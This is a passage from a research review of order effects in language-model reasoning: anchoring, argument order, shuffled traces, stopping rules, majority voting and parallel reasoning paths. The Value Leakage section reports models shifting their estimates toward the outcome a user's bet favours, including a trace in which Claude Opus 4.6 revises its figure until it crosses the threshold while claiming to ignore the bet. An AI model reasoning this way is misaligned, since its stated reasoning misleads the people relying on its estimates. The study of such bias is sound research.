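|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 48.5% |
| Networks with one-way links | 68.3% | 29.7% | 68.2% | 85.0% |
| Networks with two-way links | 87.5% | 76.5% | 87.8% | 94.8% |

Backward planning was worse in every case, but swapping the start and goal, so that the model planned forward from the original goal, removed most or all of the loss. The difficulty therefore lay mainly in writing a plan in reverse. One-way links probably made this harder, because a backward planner needs to know where each link starts and the prompt listed where it led. However, GPT-4o tended to succeed more often in whichever direction a standard search program needed fewer steps.

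With each method, the model made up to six attempts and then chose among its own plans. Mixing the two starting points gave the best results in all three rows, partly because it produced a wider variety of plans. The starting point therefore affected which plans the model found. But these problems all have objectively correct solutions, so a poor starting point leads to failure rather than to a different defensible conclusion.

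### Adding from the right

Arithmetic shows most clearly why some orders are easier. When a model adds 468 and 532 from right to left, each step needs at most two digits and a carry. It adds 8 and 2, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 6, 3 and the carried 1, and again writes 0 and carries 1. Finally, it adds 4, 5 and the carried 1 and writes 10, which completes the answer, 1000.

To add 468 and 532 and write the first digit of the answer correctly, a model working from left to right has to do the whole sum without writing anything down. The answer, 1000, begins with a 1 only because all three columns carry. If the first number were 467, the sum would be 999 and every digit would change.

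Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, trained small transformers on six tasks in which each number depends on the one before it. Models trained to write 20 numbers in that order got the entire sequence right 99.6% to 100% of the time, compared with 0.1% to 9.4% for models trained on the reverse order. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which a small model learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits almost perfectly from the lowest digit up, but did much worse from the highest digit down.

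In these tasks, the reverse order fails because it puts results before the steps that produce them, not because of a bias. Another experiment comes closer to showing an order effect. In systems of several quantities that depend on one another's earlier values, success varied sharply even among orders that placed every value after the ones it depended on. But the models were small and trained from scratch, and Sato and colleagues exclude natural language from their claims, noting that language models remain moderately accurate when the order is poor.

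A model also doesn't necessarily learn steps in the order that makes them easiest to write. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers trained on addition mastered the highest digit first and the lowest last.

### Training on shuffled steps

Models that read a shuffled reasoning trace usually give the same answer to a mathematics problem as they do with the original trace, but training a model to write shuffled traces substantially lowers its accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 reasoning traces from another model. They also trained it on several altered versions of this set and tested each version of the model on four sets of mathematics problems.

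| Training traces | Average of four sets | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct | 66.3% | 89.2% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 88.6% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 85.6% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 81.8% |

Training on correct traces raised the average score by 12.1 points. Training on traces with wrong answers produced about three-quarters of that gain, and training on fully shuffled traces produced only about a sixth. The 2024 AIME and MATH-500 count equally in these averages, although the AIME has only 30 problems, so that one answer changes its score by 3.3 points, and MATH-500 has 500. On MATH-500, which is more reliable because it is larger, the model trained on shuffled steps did worse than the model with no extra training.

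The row with every digit replaced shows a limit to the claim in the paper's subtitle that structure, "not content", is what matters. A trace with a wrong final answer may also consist mostly of sound steps.

The contrast with the reading experiments makes sense because a model that reads a shuffled trace can still find the results in it. A model that learns to write shuffled traces practices writing steps before the results they depend on, and on a new problem, it has no finished results to find. The study compares a sensible order with a broken one, so it can't show whether training on two equally sensible orders would lead to different conclusions.

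### Prompts that argue both sides

In most disputes, either side's arguments can come first. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, had models write arguments for and against every possible answer, then pick the answer with the strongest case. They report that this beat ordinary step-by-step prompting in 47 of 81 combinations of model and task.

That count overstates the method's success, because the reported breakdown implies that a win for either of two versions was enough. If all three prompts were equally good, one of the two versions would come out ahead by chance in about two-thirds of the combinations, or 54. The two versions appear to have won 42 and 38 times individually, or about half the combinations each. The procedure also always lists the supporting argument before the opposing one, and nobody tested the reverse, so the results don't show whether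 order matters.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, used the order of a model's arguments to measure its preferences. They asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about everyday dilemmas, starting with the values the model preferred most. The values that tended to come first correlated only weakly with those implied by the model's short answers to the same dilemmas. So even when a model is told to start with what it favours, its first argument is a poor guide to what it would choose.

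### Swapping which side comes first

The closest tests of swapped arguments use debates between models. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argue over whether a passage helped answer a query. One copy started from the position that it did, and the other from the position that it didn't. When the researchers swapped the starting positions, they saw no dependence on order.

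This is some evidence against a large order effect, but the test was weak. In each round, both copies responded to the same record of the previous round, so neither built its case on what the other had just said. Many of the passages were also plainly irrelevant, which left little for order to change.

Speaking order does have an effect in debates where models take turns. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Early in the debate, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes if the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones if the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. *When Order Matters* (2026) placed a strong model either before or after two weaker ones and found that the strong model was at a disadvantage when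 it spoke last. This design captures the full effect of the order in which arguments are written, including how an early speaker changes what the others say. But a model may treat another speaker's argument differently from a step in its own trace.

The closest case within a single model's output is a judge that scores a text on several criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a criterion's place in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. Because the prompt set the order of the list, the effect could come from the order in which the judge read the criteria, the order in which it wrote the scores, or both.

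No published experiment seems to have made one model write about the same two sides in both orders, within its own trace, while keeping everything else fixed. This is the most important missing comparison, and it would not be hard to run. An experimenter could take contested legal cases, open the trace with a heading for the plaintiff's arguments, let the model write, do the same for the defendant's, and then force a verdict. Half of the runs would use the headings in reverse order. The headings have to go in the trace because a reasoning model could otherwise weigh both sides before it reached them.

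Models tend to follow the order of the prompt, so the experimenter would have to vary the prompt's order separately. In this invented example, each figure is the share of verdicts for the plaintiff.

| | Plaintiff first in the trace | Defendant first in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff first in the prompt | 62% | 50% |
| Defendant first in the prompt | 58% | 46% |

Here the order of the two sides in the trace shifts the verdict by 12 points, and their order in the prompt shifts it by 4. The experimenter could then swap the two finished passages before making the model give its verdict. If the 12-point shift reversed, the model would be giving more weight to whichever side it read first. If the shift stayed the same, writing about one side first must have changed the arguments themselves.

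## Anchoring on given numbers and on the model's own first estimate

The influence of an early step is easiest to measure when both the step and the answer are numbers. Psychologists call it anchoring when an earlier number pulls a final estimate toward it. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

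The anchoring index compares the gap between the estimates with the gap between the anchors:

index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6. Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites research in which experienced legal professionals adjusted their sentencing decisions toward random numbers, in one case numbers they had rolled themselves with two dice.

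People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and another group five seconds to estimate the same product written from 8 down to 1. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Nobody had suggested a number to either group. Those who started with the small factors presumably had a smaller partial result when time ran out, so the order of the steps changed the conclusion.

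*Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes two explanations of anchoring. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, or they may test whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Similarly, a reasoning model might adjust too little from a written number, or the number might change which facts it writes down.

The position of the anchor matters too, at least for people. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 289 participants saw an anchor either before or after some background information. The index measures how far an estimate is from the anchor relative to the true value, so a lower figure means stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the background, even though the later anchor was fresher in memory. The direction is clear, but the paper reports an effect size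 of 0.52, while these averages and their standard deviations imply about 0.8.

A language model can anchor on a number in the prompt, an estimate it writes in its reasoning trace, or a guess it forms but never writes. Only the written estimate is a reasoning step, but researchers have studied numbers in prompts the most because they are the easiest to control.

### Numbers in the prompt

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested GPT-4 and two related models on 62 questions from a forecasting game. Each prompt contained one hint, usually a relevant fact, and the researchers added a second hint with either a low or a high number. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study of the same questions.

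On 12 of the questions, the second hint was another forecaster's prediction, and the models came close to copying it. One question was about the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa. GPT-4o's average forecast was 15.3 degrees Fahrenheit higher when the prompt included a prediction of 76 degrees than when it included a prediction of 60. With step-by-step reasoning, the difference was 15.9 degrees. Telling the models to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on their answer, didn't reliably help either.

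Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better. It forecast 68.5 degrees for Ottawa, close to the 68 degrees it gave without any prediction. But 68 is also the midpoint between 60 and 76, so the model may just have chosen a number in the middle. Its answers to another question support this interpretation. GPT-4 answered 234,700 without a prediction, and about 382,000 or 523,000 when it saw one of the two predictions and reasoned step by step. With both, it answered about 454,000, which is roughly halfway between those two answers and almost twice its original one.

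It's also debatable whether following another forecaster's prediction is a bias. The prediction might contain real information, and a model with little knowledge of its own could reasonably rely on it.

Huang and colleagues included anchors that are harder to justify relying on. In 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (for example, whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords) and then gave its own estimate. Another 40 questions followed an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. The researchers sampled 100 answers for each version and counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and large enough, which for the higher-or-lower questions meant an index above 0.4.

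The two reasoning models in the test were anchored least often, Qwen3-235B on 22% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%. The other nine models ranged from 27% to 61%. This doesn't establish that reasoning lowered the rate, because the reasoning models were also among the largest and most capable. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, was anchored on 27%, only slightly more than DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers also tried several remedies on two small models. One remedy made the model set a standard for its answer and think again before giving it. This lowered the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest improvement in the study. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share barely changed, from 40.0% to 40.8%. Its anchoring fell from 43.3% to 34.5% on the higher-or-lower questions but rose from 35% to 50% on those with irrelevant numbers.

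### Whether longer thinking weakens the anchor

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the study that set different limits on thinking tokens, tests this more directly because two of its models answered the same questions with thinking on and off. It used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six cognitive biases, and made 12,350 calls to seven models. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a feature that should not affect the answer, such as an anchor. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, as a share of the answer scale. It is positive if the answer shifts in the direction typical of people.

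Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that the models clearly showed in the same direction as humans. The average anchoring score was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, and it was positive for every model. The score was 1.89 standard deviations above zero across the combinations of model, thinking limit and scenario. For framing, where people's choices depend on whether a prompt describes the same outcome as a gain or a loss, the models reliably moved in the opposite direction to humans.

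Raising the limit on thinking didn't reliably reduce anchoring either, but the models didn't think for much longer at the higher limits. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens at each limit.

| Model | Thinking off | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
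| Qwen3, thinking version | not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the limit eightfold increased the amount of reasoning by 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by less than 10% for the other models. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the experiment mainly compares no thinking with a few hundred tokens or fewer. It can't show whether 10,000 tokens of reasoning would weaken an anchor.

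Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering seemed to reduce anchoring slightly. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015, which is less than a tenth of the effect (p = .057). With only five scenarios, even a consistent result is weak evidence. If the instruction did nothing, all five scores would still move in the same direction by chance one time in 16, or about 6%.

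The anchoring effect was large enough to detect with five scenarios. Thinking produced no reliable decline in anchoring, but five scenarios are too few to rule out a modest one.

Huang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to mention the anchor less in its reasoning on questions where it resisted the anchor. This is compatible with the benefit of restating the anchor. A model may mention a number because it is relying on it, while an instruction to list all the numbers may make it easier to identify one as irrelevant.

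### What the model already knows

Anchoring also depends on whether the model has an answer of its own. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. For an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so the paper acknowledges that using it may be rational. Confidence may matter more than accuracy, since *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, and remained susceptible when they were accurate but unsure.

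A number that the prompt describes as random should not affect the model's estimate, however little the model knows. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this with factual questions and anchors that the prompt attributed to an unrelated random-number generator. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors. Qwen3-8B with thinking off had an index of 0.95, so it nearly repeated the random number. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices.

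The strong models may already have known the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many in a preliminary round that Jhang excluded its anchoring results from the main statistical tests. Those results therefore don't show how well the model resists a random number when it has to guess.

Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one and averaged them. This lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. A model writes the five estimates one after another in a single response, so each can influence the next, and averaging them doesn't necessarily cancel out an error they share.

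### Estimates that the model writes itself

Once a model has written a first estimate, that number is in its context, just as a number from the user would be. *Value Leakage* studies such estimates using questions whose answers can't be looked up, such as how many black spots all living giraffes have in total. The user mentions a bet with a friend. If the model's estimate is above a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Half of the prompts swap the two causes.

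The threshold is the model's median answer when the prompt doesn't mention a bet, so if the bet had no effect, about half of the model's answers would fall on the favoured side. The threshold could itself act as an anchor, but both versions of the prompt use the same number, so any anchoring effect should cancel out. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers on the favoured side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

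In one trace, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated no more than 40 million giraffe spots. The model first calculated 54 million, then 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million, and stopped at 36 million. It changed its assumption about the number of spots per giraffe several times, while writing that it would ignore the bet. Belief entrenchment would have kept the estimate near 54 million, which would have sent the money to the bad cause, but the model revised it until it fell below the limit.

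First estimates still predicted final ones. At maximum reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.8's final estimate was on the favoured side 92% of the time when its first estimate was also on that side, and 48% of the time when it wasn't. The researchers think this is probably anchoring.

That 44-point gap has other possible explanations. A trace that starts with a high figure for spots per giraffe may keep it because the later reasoning gives no reason to change it. The figures also combine nine questions. If thinking about the bet raises all of a model's estimates on one question, its first and last estimates will both tend to be on the favoured side when high numbers help the good cause, and on the other side when they don't. The first estimate would then predict the last without influencing it.

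Anchoring also can't explain why the model crossed the threshold much more often in one direction. It left the favoured side in 8% of cases and the other side in 48%. A reluctance to move away from the first number would slow revisions in both directions.

A cleaner test would remove the bet and start the trace with a planted calculation that gives a first estimate of either 20 million or 60 million spots. The model would continue from there, and the experimenter could calculate the anchoring index from its final answers. If those averaged 30 million after the low estimate and 50 million after the high one, the index would be 0.5. The results would need the same caution as other tests that use planted text.

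Writing an estimate early isn't always harmful. In a pilot by Jhang, GPT-4o mini estimated probabilities in short stories that gave it the necessary figures. Its average error was 10.9 percentage points when it gave one estimate, 19.3 when it gave five in any order, and 7.3 when it wrote a single best estimate first and then five more in ascending order. Each condition had only four problems, and the instruction to sort the five estimates may have contributed to the improvement.

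### How a stopping rule can bias unbiased estimates

The giraffe trace suggests that a model's first estimate may influence how long it keeps looking for another. That alone can bias the final answer, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Suppose each of a model's estimates is independent and equally likely to fall on the favoured side or the other. The model always keeps a favoured first estimate. If the first estimate is disfavoured, the model replaces it half the time and keeps the new estimate wherever it falls. In 800 traces, 400 first estimates are favoured. Of the 400 disfavoured ones, the model keeps 200 and replaces 200, and 100 of the replacements are favoured.

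| Traces | Number | Favoured final answers | Share favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 600 | 400 | 66.7% |
| Two estimates | 200 | 100 | 50.0% |
| All | 800 | 500 | 62.5% |

62.5% of the final answers are favoured, although neither the first estimates nor the replacements are biased. The bias comes entirely from choosing when to stop, and a reader of a single trace would see nothing wrong with either estimate.

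The longer traces nevertheless look unbiased, while the shorter ones look heavily biased, because all the traces with a favoured first estimate stay in the short group and half of those with a disfavoured one move to the long group. Encouraging the model to make more second estimates could increase the bias, even though this correlation might suggest that they protect against it. If the model replaced every disfavoured first estimate instead of half of them, the share of favoured answers would rise from 62.5% to 75%. If it replaced disfavoured estimates up to three times in a row, the share would reach 94%, slightly above the rate for the most biased models in *Value Leakage*.

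The correlation in this example depends on allowing only one replacement. If the model could continue indefinitely, replacing half of its disfavoured estimates each time, two-thirds of the answers would be favoured at every length, and length would not correlate with bias. Selective stopping can therefore make longer traces look less biased, but it does not always do so.

Selective stopping may help explain why longer traces were associated with less bias in most of the real models. Most models reasoned for longer and made more estimates after a first estimate on the disfavoured side. In Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, short traces usually started far on the favoured side, while long ones started closer to the threshold.

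Claude models were less biased in this task at higher effort settings, which is separate evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias. Selective stopping can't explain this in the same way, because the researchers chose the setting before the model made its first estimate. A higher setting might make a model check its favoured estimates as well as the others. In the coin example, a model that replaced every first estimate, whichever side it fell on, would have no bias.

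Selective stopping also can't fully explain the gap between the two versions, because the first estimates already differed. For Claude Opus 4.7, the median first estimate was 8% above the threshold when high numbers helped the good cause, and level with it when low numbers did. By the end of the reasoning, the medians were 12% above and 12% below. Selective stopping could have contributed to that widening.

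### Guesses that the model doesn't write down

Dang and colleagues linked excessive reflection to a model's unwritten first guesses, which they measured by making the model answer before any reasoning. They collected 64 of these answers per question, using several prompts, and compared them with the model's answer after normal reasoning. On one AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1's immediate answers were around 20. When it reasoned, it found the correct answer, 211, but kept checking long afterward.

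The researchers then split each question set in half by how much the immediate answers differed from the reasoned one. They measured this difference by the average distance for numerical answers and by the share of immediate answers that disagreed for multiple-choice questions. The table shows how much longer the traces were in the half with more conflict.

| Task | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1, 14B version |
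|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, in Chinese | 32% | 21% | 30% |
| Logic puzzles | 42% | 26% | 21% |
| AIME 2024 | 23% | 32% | 43% |

Hard questions could produce this pattern, since they lead to both poor guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues reply that the models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer whether the conflict was large or small. The extra length came afterward, when the models were checking. This reply is reasonable for the letter-counting task, where the questions are much alike.

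The AIME figures are less convincing. The set has only 30 problems, and the immediate answers were almost never right. If a model tends to guess small numbers, the distance between guess and answer mostly reflects the size of the answer.

Two experiments with the 14-billion-parameter model tested whether the guess causes the extra checking. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had written its first answer, leaving it only its own reasoning to work from. The text after the first answer became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy hardly changed on letter counting and rose from 36.7% to 46.7% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems out of 30.

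This fits the idea that returning to the question revives the original guess. Just before the model wrote a word such as "Wait", its attention to the question (how heavily it drew on those tokens) rose to more than four times the usual level. But a model checking its work would also return to the question, and deleting the question would cut that checking short too. So the experiment shows that access to the question prolongs reasoning, but it doesn't show that the original guess does.

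The second experiment changed the guess itself. For each letter-counting question, the researchers trained the model on 50 differently worded statements of an answer, then asked it the question. The statements gave a wrong answer if the model's guess had agreed with its reasoning, and the right answer if it had not. As a control, the researchers trained the model on statements about other questions.

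| Training | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to this question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Wrong answers to other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Right answer to this question | 412.1 | 76.6% |
| Right answers to other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |

A wrong guess made the reasoning 28% longer, and a right one made it 31% shorter. This is good evidence that the guess affects how much the model checks, although it comes from one model and one very simple task.

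The effect on the conclusion was smaller. Even after training on 50 statements of a wrong answer, the model reached the right one by reasoning 83.4% of the time, only 6 percentage points less often than the control. A model counting letters can correct its first impression by spelling out the word and counting again. A model estimating giraffe spots can also recalculate repeatedly, but each new figure depends on assumptions it can't check. An early number can therefore influence the conclusion more, and so can the decision about when to stop.

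## Whether sampling several lines of reasoning reduces order effects

If a model's conclusion depends on the reasoning path it happens to take, separate attempts at the same question should sometimes disagree, and combining them should help. Methods that combine several attempts therefore also test for path dependence. The simplest is majority voting, or self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times with random sampling and software returns the most common answer.

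### What a vote can remove

Suppose every question has two possible answers and each trace is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of five traces is right when at least three are, which happens 68% of the time. Now suppose instead that every trace gets the same 60% of questions right and the same 40% wrong. Each trace is still right 60% of the time, but all five agree on every question, so voting leaves accuracy at 60%.

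Voting removes chance differences between reasoning paths but not a starting bias they share, and it can even strengthen that bias. If each path is right only 40% of the time on some question, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time. All paths also share any anchor in the prompt, so telling the model to restate the numbers, which seemed to help slightly, is a more plausible remedy than sampling more paths.

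Most real cases fall between these extremes. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the correlation between votes is γ, the result of n votes is only as stable as that of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones. In the example where all five traces always agree, the correlation is 1 and the five votes are worth one. The paper also proves that if a shared cause can push the whole group below chance, some error remains no matter how many votes are added. Otherwise, the error still shrinks toward zero as votes are added, but correlation makes it shrink more slowly.

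### How often separate traces make the same mistake

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how similar a model's errors are with thinking on and off. Qwen3 models can run either way, so the comparison uses the same model in both modes. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If five of the eight are wrong and four of those five agree, the chance is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 60%.

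| Problems | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with thinking on in all ten comparisons. The pattern also held among problems on which both modes made at least two errors, in all nine comparisons with enough such problems, so it isn't just because the thinking mode fails on harder problems. GPQA has three wrong options per question, so random errors would match only a third of the time.

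This fits the earlier finding that separate traces for a problem tend to pass through the same intermediate guesses, but it doesn't show where the traces go wrong. They may start from the same initial guess, or they may reach the same plausible mistake through different steps.

Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

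On some tasks, voting across runs can correct even less. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters it stood in for. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4%, below the 78.5% for a single call, because two or more runs often misread the video in the same way.

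Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, which is hard for the vote to match because it also counts the weakest models.

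### Reasoning along parallel paths

Wen and colleagues designed ParaThinker to overcome the "Tunnel Vision" they inferred from their experiment with wrong prefixes. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to write up to eight reasoning paths at once. Each path starts with a different learned marker to encourage variety, and the model generates each one without access to the others. When the first path ends, the software stops the rest, and the model reads all of them before writing an answer.

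The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. For the single path, it uses the length limit that worked best.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One path | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Majority vote over eight paths | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker with eight paths | 63.2% | 77.0% |
| Original model reads eight paths joined end to end | 35.7% | 57.7% |

ParaThinker scored 12.3 points higher than a single reasoning path with the smaller model and 7.5 points higher with the larger one. Plain voting, which needs no special training, gained 9.5 and 6.9 points, so most of the benefit comes from making several attempts.

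Generating eight paths increased delay by only 7.1% on average, because the hardware can generate them together. But eight paths can use up to eight times as many tokens as one, and the method needs fine-tuning on about 6,200 problems with six solutions each. It also does badly when tokens are scarce. On the 2024 AIME, with 8,000 tokens in total, eight paths scored 7.9% and one path scored 23.5%. With 128,000 tokens, eight paths scored 48.1% and one path scored 27.4%, although a single path can finish long before it reaches that limit.

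The gains from voting show that traces for the same question often reach different answers, but these differences could come from random errors near the end rather than from the first steps. One could test this by sampling eight continuations of a single opening and comparing their vote with a vote over eight complete traces. If the opening largely determines the answer, voting should help less among the continuations.

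The poor result for joined paths may involve an order effect. Wen and colleagues attribute it to the way the model encodes position, which gives distant text less weight and so reduces the influence of earlier paths. This explanation doesn't fit the larger model well. It scored 57.2% with two joined paths and 57.7% with eight, though the first path is much further from the answer in the second case. Reversing the order of the paths would be a more direct test.

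### When the paths split and when they agree

A model can also learn when to split its reasoning, whereas ParaThinker splits at the start. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pause at any point, explore several paths, summarise them and continue. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 48.9% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.1% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

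As training went on, the parallel block moved later in the solution. The researchers conclude that the model first used parallel paths to explore and later to check an answer it had already found, and they give one example of each use. The trend in position is weaker evidence because they measured position relative to the solution's length, so the same trend could appear if the model wrote less after the block.

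If this interpretation is right, training for correct answers can remove the kind of branching that would best protect against a bad start. Paths that split after the model has found an answer all share the same earlier reasoning, including any mistake in it.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, studied when separate reasoning traces come to agree. They forced an answer from each trace every 500 tokens and recorded the majority answer. On average, the final majority answer first took the lead 31% of the way through the longest trace, but early majorities were often unstable.

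The 31% also makes agreement look earlier than it is for a typical trace, because it is a share of the longest trace's length and a few traces are very long. With 64 traces from Qwen3-0.6B, the longest averaged about 31,600 tokens and the mean was about 14,800. If the 31% held for this model, the winning answer would take the lead at about 9,800 tokens, or about two-thirds of the average length.

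The method stops every trace once the majority answer has stayed the same for several checks in a row, and drops any trace that keeps disagreeing with that answer. For Qwen3-0.6B, this cut the length of the longest trace by 35.8% and the total number of tokens by 22.2%, while accuracy went from 22.8% to 23.3%. Dropping disagreeing traces could lower accuracy if the early majority shares a bias, but it didn't on these problems.

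### Discarding weak openings

A system can also evaluate the paths before they are finished. For each question, Liao and colleagues sampled the first 512 tokens of 64 paths. A reward model trained to score steps of mathematical reasoning rated these openings. The original model continued only the 16 highest-rated ones, and a majority vote decided the answer.

| Model | Vote over all 64 | Vote over the best 16 | Tokens used, compared with all 64 |
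|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | 41.2% | 41.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 70.2% | 70.1% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8% | 68.9% | 28% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 57.6% | 57.9% | 29% |

The method therefore used about 70% less computation at roughly equal accuracy. Almost all of that reduction comes from finishing only a quarter of the traces, so a vote over 16 traces picked at random would need about as much computation. To show that the scores are useful, the method would have to outperform that vote. Liao and colleagues report that openings of 256 tokens worked less well, perhaps because they contain too little reasoning to judge, which suggests that the scores do carry information. Three reward models gave similar results, which could mean that all three recognise good openings or that the choice among openings matters little.

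At most, this shows that openings help predict which traces are worth finishing, not that a weak opening causes a wrong answer. The vote would be the same if the 48 discarded traces would have produced the same mix of answers as the other 16. Even if high-scoring openings are followed by correct answers more often, the reward model may be responding to something that accompanies a good approach, such as tidy notation.

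### When every path reads the prompt in the same order

Resampling a model's reasoning does not change the prompt, so any position bias in how the model reads the prompt affects every sample. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-4o. On long documents, combining eight samples significantly improved results in only three of 56 combinations of model and dataset, and often made results worse.

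Researchers then hid one useful document among others and asked a model which document held the answer. When the useful document came last of 30, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases. Accuracy also fell steadily as the same kind of document moved later in the prompt, which suggests that the samples shared a bias. The 60% figure alone doesn't prove this, because eight independent samples would all fail 61% of the time if each had a 6% chance of success.

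Position bias may not explain all of the losses. For most tasks, GPT-4o picked the best of the eight responses, so there was no vote. The researchers also compared the result with a single response made of the most probable tokens. They sampled the eight more randomly, which could have made each of them worse.

These models weren't trained to reason at length. Reasoning reduced this kind of position bias in Li and colleagues' tests, but nobody seems to have repeated the long-document voting test with current reasoning models.

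In the closest newer test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 48 short GPQA questions, in the original option order and in two shuffled ones. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. A large majority in one order can therefore reflect an option's position. The majority vote's accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few questions. Familiarity with the published option order might explain a drop in accuracy. A simple preference for some letters shouldn't lower accuracy much, since the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

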